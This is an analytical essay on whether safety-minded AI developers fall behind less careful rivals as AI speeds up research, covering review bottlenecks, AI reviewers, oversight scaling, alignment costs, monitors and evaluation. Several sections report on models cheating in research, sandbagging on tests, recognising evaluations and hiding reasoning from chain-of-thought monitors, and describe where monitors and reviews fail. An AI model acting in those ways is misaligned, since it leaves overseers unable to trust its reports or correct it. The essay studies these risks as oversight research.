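Nobody has measured $x$ directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave researchers no speed-up, and for the gain over those 16 points they use the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. That is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. On this estimate, $b$ is negative.

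The answer is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. In a July note on the paper, two of its contributors at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The effect per index point also seems to be rising. The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is eight points better, that doubling is again about 9% per point, but if it is only four points better, the figure is 19%, which is above the threshold. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

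In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam puts the feedback much lower, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The fourfold figure implies that it need only be about 1.7 times stronger. Much of this difference could come from how much one believes the staff. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those numbers instead of four in the calculation that gave 1.7 would mean the loop has to become about three and a half to seven times stronger.

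There are good reasons to use a lower figure than the speed-ups people report for their own work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineers do only part of the relevant work, experiments also need compute, and progress comes from larger training runs and more data as well as better algorithms.

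If Naam is right, a careful developer that keeps up its investment has little to fear from compounding, because its rival's extra capability does not build on itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists the evidence on each side. Naam's evidence included the lack of any visible acceleration in AI progress as of September. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. On the other side, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards great persistence in collecting easy gains, and that models recently went from very poor to extraordinarily good at mathematics.

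### What the recent acceleration implies

METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens Naam's point about the missing acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. It concluded overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

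According to Infobae, METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also thought its figure could be too low if automation spreads to more kinds of research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in the company's own safety policy.

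A doubling would fit either a positive $b$ or a single increase in $k$, as when a laboratory adopts a much better tool and then works at a new, steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and give two ways it could end. First, the improvement may have a low limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Second, AI may speed up only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain must come from the other step.

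The doubling matters to a careful developer even if the pace increases no further. At 1.9 times the old pace, a four-month delay puts the developer as many index points behind as a delay of seven and a half months used to. A test that the developer could run in 2025 without falling too far behind could therefore put it further behind in 2026, even if the test takes no longer.

### If AI did all the research

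Current estimates describe people working with AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether, once AI can do all of the research itself, better software could sustain accelerating progress without additional hardware.

The answer depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress, $\lambda$, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, $\beta$. The value of $\lambda$ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less if they duplicate each other's work. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, and $b$ equals $\lambda - \beta$. Progress accelerates if the returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$, exceed 1.

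The available estimates are very close to that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues of returns of 0.83 in computer chess, where the data are best. The standard error was 0.15, so the estimate is little more than one standard error from the threshold. If $\lambda$ is 1, their central estimate gives a $b$ of about −0.2. With $k$ constant, the rival in the earlier example would be 1.7 times as capable after ten years, and could never become more than about three times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for frontier AI, which would put $b$ at exactly zero under full automation, and the ratio would then have no upper limit.

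*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the evidence as inconclusive but recommends preparing for explosive growth anyway. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, and small errors in estimating either effect can change the sign of $b$.

Later work questions whether more AI researchers would help so much without more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. If substitution is easy, returns above 1 are still enough for software progress to explode. If the two are strong complements, additional AI researchers eventually contribute almost nothing because they are waiting for chips. Software progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a constant number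 of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's attempt to measure which case applies as inconclusive. A compute bottleneck would help a careful developer by limiting its rival's acceleration, but only if the careful developer could get enough chips itself.

Both people and chips can limit AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity ultimately grows only as fast as the slower of two processes: how quickly effective compute grows and how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. If that share shrinks slowly, the human tasks limit growth however good the models become.

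This raises a harder problem for a careful developer than the 20% handicap. In all the examples, care reduced $k$ and left $b$ alone. But a developer that chooses to reserve for people some tasks that its rival has automated may also weaken its feedback. If both lineages have a $k$ of 1/24, but $b = 1$ for the rival and $b = 0$ for the careful developer, the rival reaches a capability of 24 in month 23 and the careful lineage does so in month 76. The careful lineage is then more than four years behind, whereas a 20% handicap in $k$ alone would have delayed it by less than six months.

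## Human review when the rest of the cycle speeds up

Premise 3 of the argument is that care does not take less time or fewer resources as models improve. If people do the checking, it takes up a growing share of the cycle, because they take as long as before while models speed up the building.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. Let $f$ be the fraction of the original time spent on that part, and let it become $s$ times as fast. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

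$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

$S$ cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $s$ gets. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. A tool that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times as fast.

Suppose a careful developer's cycle has 80 days of building and 20 days of human review. If building becomes ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 28 days, and review takes up 71% of it. A rival that skips the review goes from 80 days to 8. The careful lineage therefore drops from 80% of its rival's speed to 29%, even though the review still takes 20 days. In the previous section's main examples, it stayed at 80%.

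But a rival probably could not finish a generation in 8 days, because large training runs take weeks however quickly someone writes the code. If 15 of the 80 building days are training runs that nobody can shorten, the other 65 days shrink to 6.5. The rival then needs 21.5 days and the careful developer 41.5, about 1.9 times as long.

| Speed-up in the rest of building | Ratio of cycle times if all building speeds up | Ratio if 15 days of training runs do not |
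|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 26 | 2.3 |

The ratio is 1 plus 20 days divided by the rival's cycle time, so the relative delay from review depends on the rival's own bottlenecks. With the fixed training runs, the ratio cannot exceed 2.33. Shortages of human labour or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the possible bottlenecks, would lower it further by slowing the rival. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

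### Rearranging the work

A careful developer can also save time without reviewing any less. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that overlapping building with checking can shorten a project without reducing the total work. If people could do 15 of their 20 days of review during the training runs, the careful cycle would take 26.5 days against the rival's 21.5, only 1.23 times as long. Reviewers could read code and inspect training data during the runs, but they could not test the finished model. Overlap is also risky, because a serious flaw found halfway through a run may mean starting the run again.

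A careful developer could also review less often. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to human effort in AI-assisted work, mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that one can use extra speed to do more work in the same time. In the first example, the developer could build for 80 days at the new pace, fitting ten generations' worth of improvement into one, and then review for 20. It would take 100 days to do what its rival does in 80, which brings the ratio back to 1.25. But this assumes that a model with ten times as many changes takes no longer to review. The developer would also have no intermediate models to help with its research, and its reviewers would have to judge a much larger jump in capability.

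### What happens to overloaded reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through such a change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It estimates the effect of AI by comparing how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

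Output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026. The company's number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of all pull requests with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

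So the company kept up mostly by having work bypass its reviewers. It is hard to tell what harm, if any, this did. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures would be even less informative about alignment, because a subtle fault in training code may not cause any failure that would lead an engineer to reverse the change.

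This was one company, with no limits on its spending on AI tools, and its reviewers were checking ordinary software. Frontier developers may have moved further in the same direction. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who thinks people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations ago. These are individual remarks, but they suggest that even a developer with a reputation for care may no longer do all the human review that the worked example assumes. Some companies have dropped human review on principle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*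 (2026) cites StrongDM, which tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

### How much the rival still needs people

A rival that skips every safety check may still need people to get its research done. OpenAI found that people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. An AI classifier sorted the agent sessions, which ran from January to July 2026, by whether the task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

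An intervention of this kind is different from a safety review. The person may only be telling the agent that its output is wrong and to try again, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the intervention rate does not show whether anyone understood the code. But these interventions mean that a rival's cycle also includes human time, and the more it includes, the smaller the proportional slowdown from review.

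Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how AI agents do research without human direction. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, \$3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

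The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, close to those the authors had first tried, but within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. Neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

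Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions rather than raising scores on known tests, where agents do much better. They plan to repeat the study with stronger models. For now, the result makes an 8-day cycle without people look unlikely.

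Good review can also take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each needed an expert on the exact question who would spend days on the grading. The agents had taken about six days to produce the work.

### Reviewing a sample

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. A careful developer would like to cut review time without widening that gap.

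One way is to check a sample thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, somewhat as in a thesis defence. If those people cannot explain what they have made, they must pause its development and any release that depends on it until they can. If a fraction $p$ of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

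$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a limit of 90 minutes per audit meeting, so 17 audits would take up to about 26 hours of meetings, plus preparation. The auditors would need 90 audits if the failure rate were 5%, and 459 if it were 1%.

Sampling can therefore reveal that people have generally stopped understanding their own work, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous change. If one change in 10,000 contains a serious fault, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in one team, a small random sample may miss that team, so the auditors may need to sample from each part of the organisation.

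The auditors' mistakes should be fairly independent of the model's, because the auditors must judge the work from their own understanding and the people they question cannot use AI to answer. But they may use AI to prepare, and a model that misdescribes the work could mislead them before the meeting starts.

### Reviewing only the important decisions

Reviewing only high-stakes decisions could save just as much time. If people reviewed only the tenth of decisions that carried most of the risk, and this took 2 days instead of 20, the careful cycle in the first example would take 10 days and the rival's 8, which is again a ratio of 1.25. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

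It is hard to know in advance which decisions are important. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could recognise the test from the file name, which would make the result unreliable. Few developers would count naming a file as a high-stakes decision, and the person who later approves the model would see a good test score and have no reason to look further.

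The independence of human review depends on who chooses which decisions people read. Reviewers bring their own judgement to the important decisions they read, but if a model chooses what they see, it may leave out decisions with faults it cannot recognise.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers can save the most time, because they speed up along with the builders. If review also became ten times as fast, it would take 2 days and the ratio would stay at 1.25 indefinitely. With the fixed training runs, review would need to become only about 3.7 times as fast to keep that ratio.

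AI reviewers seem able to notice real problems. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the objections that human experts later made, including that an agent had hand-picked its test cases. But they listed fatal objections next to minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how accurate the harsher reviewers were, because both papers under review were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

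A larger worry is that the builder and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults. A second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors would cut this to 1%, but if the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first one missed, 6% get through.

Two studies of models answering test questions suggest that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability rises, beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce. Neither study tested whether models can spot misalignment in research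 code. But in a lineage where Claude checks Claude, both models have the same developer, which is one of the similarities the first study linked to shared errors.

A developer could use another company's model as the reviewer. This might help catch faults specific to the developer's own lineage, but it would mean showing confidential work to a competitor's system. The developer could also measure how often its usual checks miss sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for this called oversight red-teaming, in which a developer directs an AI to sabotage an experiment and sees whether the checks catch it. The measured rate would cover only the kinds of sabotage someone has thought of.

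### When the overseer is weaker

An older model that the developer has already checked might be a more trustworthy reviewer, since it predates whatever the latest training introduced, but it is also less capable than the model it has to oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied how much this matters by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or see through a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. The paper gives the players Elo ratings, under which a player 400 points weaker than its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

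Results differed widely between the games. In one, Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. As models became more capable, they improved much faster as Houdini than as Guard. In another, the Guard judges a debate between two models. More capable Guards did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues then calculated how well trusted models could oversee a system 400 points above them in general ability, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 10.0% in the code game, and 13.5% and 9.4% in the other two. All four rates were lower when the system being overseen was stronger still.

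Smaller steps between generations help only up to a point, because every step in the chain has to succeed. Suppose the Guard's role is easier, giving a Guard a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final system is 500 points more capable than the first Guard. By the formula that Engels and colleagues use, overseeing the final system directly succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model the chance rises to 18%, but with two it falls to 16%.

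These games are simple, and the hidden flaws in the code game were often obvious to humans, so the percentages are not forecasts for any laboratory. But the calculation is evidence against packing ten generations into one and reviewing them together, at least where the gap between reviewer and model is already large. It also supports giving overseers tasks in which extra capability helps them more than it helps their opponents.

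### Automating alignment research

The 20 days of checking in the example would include finding repairs and testing them, and models may be able to do much of that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on one failure at a time in small open models. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the score for the others to see. A team could continue for up to 48 hours. (The experiment in which Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 was a smaller part of the same study.)

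The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents had never seen, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers were also given up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about \$4 an hour and a researcher \$150. The comparison is biased towards the agents, though, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

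If 15 of the 20 days of checking go to work of this kind, which speeds up tenfold, and the other 5 need human judgement, checking then takes 6.5 days. With the length of training runs fixed, the careful cycle takes 28 days and the less careful one takes 21.5, so the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.3.

The review was again not very independent, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code before each run, and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. The 39 cases it found are a minimum, because the monitor would have missed any trick that looked innocent. But some safeguards did not depend on a model's judgment. The operating system kept the agents from accessing the final test data, and any method that damaged general ability on fixed tests was disqualified automatically.

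Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that such safeguards are unavailable where they are most needed, because someone eventually has to estimate how likely it is that the next model is scheming. No benchmark measures this directly, so the estimate depends on judging what many indirect results imply and how far they share the same errors. People are bad at such judgements. Training agents to win human approval could leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same weights and training data may all make them. The resulting safety assessment could be convincing but wrong, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure this risk, but Chen and colleagues accept the distinction their argument relies on and limit their own claims to failures that existing tests can detect.

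They also expect alignment research to speed up less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and studying such a failure takes many long runs. If 10 of the 15 days of automated checking were tests that had to run at full length, checking would take 15.5 days instead of 6.5, and the ratio would rise back to 1.7.

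## Which alignment costs shrink, hold steady or grow

Human review is one of several alignment costs. A careful developer may also lose some capability in training, run safety checks on every answer, build new tests, avoid certain methods, secure its computers and withhold features from customers. According to Premise 3, these costs don't shrink as models improve. That is clearly wrong for some of them, but may well be right for the ones that matter most to a lineage.

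Those are the costs of preventing misalignment rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, distinguishes the danger that malicious people will use the model to attack computer systems from the danger that the model will take harmful actions nobody asked for. A filter that blocks customers' questions about pathogens addresses only misuse and doesn't affect the next model. But if a model cheats in its research, it can affect the data, code and test results that go into its successor.

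### Capability lost in training

Researchers usually measure this cost in points lost on general tests, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026).

Early results suggested that the loss would be small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues put a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant in front of the user's text. Small models became worse at tasks such as coding, presumably because the prompt interfered with the task, but larger models did about as well with the prompt as without it.

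A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3 got worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, after being trained with human ratings. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the new training greatly reduced these losses, and people liked the model's answers just as much as they did without it.

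The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The refusals followed a short, fixed thought in one version of the experiment and long reasoning in the other.

| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
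|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer but lowered its score by 31 points, more than it had gained from learning to reason. The longer examples lowered its score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful requests.

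The loss also depended on how well the examples suited the model. The longer examples came from a DeepSeek model. When Huang and colleagues trained another model on them, one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, it lost only one point on a science test but became just slightly safer. A third model lost eight points on the same test and became no safer. At least some of the tax therefore comes from badly chosen training data. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so these results are a poor guide to how much capability a frontier developer's model would lose after months of work on the problem.

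Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the tax by changing how the model learns. At each step of training, let $s$ be the change to the network that most improves safety and $r$ the change that most improves reasoning. If the inner product $s \cdot r$ is negative, the safety step makes reasoning worse. They then replace $s$ with

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot r}{|r|^2}\,r,$$

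which removes the part of the step that works against reasoning. Imagine a network with only two adjustable numbers, where $r = (0, 1)$. If $s = (3, -1)$, the corrected step is $(3, 0)$, which keeps 95% of the original step's length. But if $s = (1, -3)$, the corrected step is $(1, 0)$, which keeps only 32%. The model keeps its ability to reason but learns safe behaviour more slowly, so a severe conflict still has a cost. Sun and colleagues try to limit this by choosing reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with the safety training.

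Models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters reportedly became safer without any loss of general reasoning. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, because it holds only approximately, for small steps, and for the kinds of reasoning included in the training data.

Other researchers intervene earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to pretraining has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts complexity as part of the tax, since developers are less likely to adopt a method if it requires rebuilding their training process. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that different studies measure different parts of the trade-off and recommends against assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

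Alignment costs seem to be falling, but much of this evidence concerns misuse. Huang and colleagues measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it reports its own research honestly. Chen and colleagues' experiments on ten alignment failures are more relevant to a self-correcting lineage, and there too the best repairs largely preserved the models' abilities.

Even when alignment training lowers a model's scores, the loss doesn't have to carry over to the next generation. If a developer pretrains each model from scratch, the new model doesn't reuse the old one's weights, so the loss affects it only to the extent that the old model is a worse research assistant.

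### Safeguards that run alongside the model

The natural measures of a safeguard's burden on a product already in use are the extra computing power per answer and the share of harmless requests the system wrongly refuses. Both have fallen a lot for one well-documented safeguard.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes smaller models that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous content, using written rules about what to allow. These models added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds about 1% to the cost and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

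Anthropic's first improvement actually made the system more expensive. A single classifier that read each request together with its answer was more accurate but increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check uses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer, and it sends only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive classifiers. If the first check adds a fraction $c_1$ to the cost of an answer, the second adds $c_2$, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes to the second, the average overhead is

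$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a light check run on every exchange adds 0.5% to compute, and a heavier check adds 50% when it runs. If one exchange in 100 needs the heavier check, the two together add only 1% on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the finished system used one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.

Models may also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones without a separate classifier. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.6 generation and refused fewer legitimate ones.

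The amount of checking has grown, however. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and on everything else the models read, including files and search results. The classifiers screen for problems in cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). A developer can therefore need more checks even as the cost of each one falls.

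Misalignment requires a different kind of check. With Astra, OpenAI monitors every customer task in which the model uses tools, looking for unauthorised behaviour in its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. An agent that works for longer produces more for the monitor to read, so the monitor's compute may stay roughly proportional to the agent's. A quick first check could perhaps reduce the compute needed, as it did for Anthropic. But an unauthorised action can look much like an authorised one unless the monitor knows what the user asked for, so a quick check may miss more here.

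### Testing a new model

Testing a model to a given level of confidence takes money, computing power, staff time and calendar time. Money seems to be the smallest constraint. *GPT-6*, a commentary written before that model existed, gives a guess that a developer might spend \$25 million on tests for dangerous capabilities and \$25 billion to \$75 billion on training. Testing would then add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. Both estimates are very rough, and a developer short of time can't necessarily buy more.

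Longer tasks make tests slower. To find out how a model behaves after eight hours of independent work, a developer has to let it work for eight hours. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, but this increases the computing bill, and the test still takes at least as long as one run.

Developers also have to keep replacing their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer set of difficult conversations, introduced because recent models did so well on the old ones. For the same reason, OpenAI dropped two tests of whether models resist malicious instructions hidden in other material. Astra scored 99.99% on one of the remaining tests of whether users can override a developer's instructions, so that test will probably need replacing too. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare alignment in more ordinary work. Less than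 three weeks after the release, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published new results for Astra.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere. OpenAI looks for cases where Astra's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or monitored, and for the more serious cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

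A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. A developer that takes the possibility seriously has to make its tests harder to distinguish from real work, which takes more effort as models get better at noticing the difference.

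### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Being careful can put a developer at a disadvantage by ruling out some training methods and designs. Reasoning models often write down that they intend to cheat before they do so, which gives a monitor a chance to catch them. Penalising a model for writing such thoughts might teach it to omit them and cheat anyway, so a careful developer gives up this training signal. It might also have to give up penalties for long reasoning, which save computing power, and designs that do more of the reasoning inside the network, where nobody can read it.

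In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's outputs. Their score is the share of misbehaviour (or whatever else the monitor is looking for) that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

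They then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and let each one reason for different lengths of time. A developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it needed more compute to produce an answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute, or the slight loss of capability, the "monitorability tax".

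The researchers trained each model only once and tested capability mainly in mathematics, science and coding. They also left out how long users have to wait, which matters for a lineage because slower answers could slow every experiment the model takes part in. They did find some less demanding ways to help the monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions about what it had just done produced more evidence, and a developer needs to do this only when something looks suspicious.

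In that study, reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Less than a year later, OpenAI's system card for Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Its score for this was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described models' lack of such control as good news for safety.

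OpenAI stresses that the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the system card at length, monitorability also fell in the company's standard tests, where nobody encouraged evasion.

The cause of the decline is in dispute. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which the network processes information repeatedly before it writes anything. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports OpenAI's claim that this technique had little or nothing to do with the decline, but expresses doubt about it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) found that several safety experts worried more that other developers would copy the technique and take it further, which could make their models' reasoning completely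 unreadable. Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead the creation of an industry standard.

New designs do not always make monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time. Monitors did about as well with it as with ordinary Gemma. However, the model wrote many blocks in sequence during these tests, so much of its reasoning was still visible between blocks, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show.

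If unreadable designs are much more efficient, refusing to use them could set a careful developer back more than most other precautions. The disadvantage could also carry over to later models, because a developer that gives up one improvement may lack the foundation for the next. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much more efficient these designs would be, and two generations of OpenAI's models are too few to establish a trend in monitorability.

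### Securing the training environment

Developers have to prevent outsiders from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and keep the model from escaping its training environment. Both require engineering work and delay some experiments.

OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them, isolated the systems that run it, and monitored all internal tasks in which it used tools. The monitoring system can alert people, who can stop the work. New versions also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use.

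OpenAI required its strictest protections for all work involving Astra and for other cybersecurity work. Many projects therefore stayed paused until staff could move them to new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, because the restrictions would otherwise have delayed the research needed to make the model safer.

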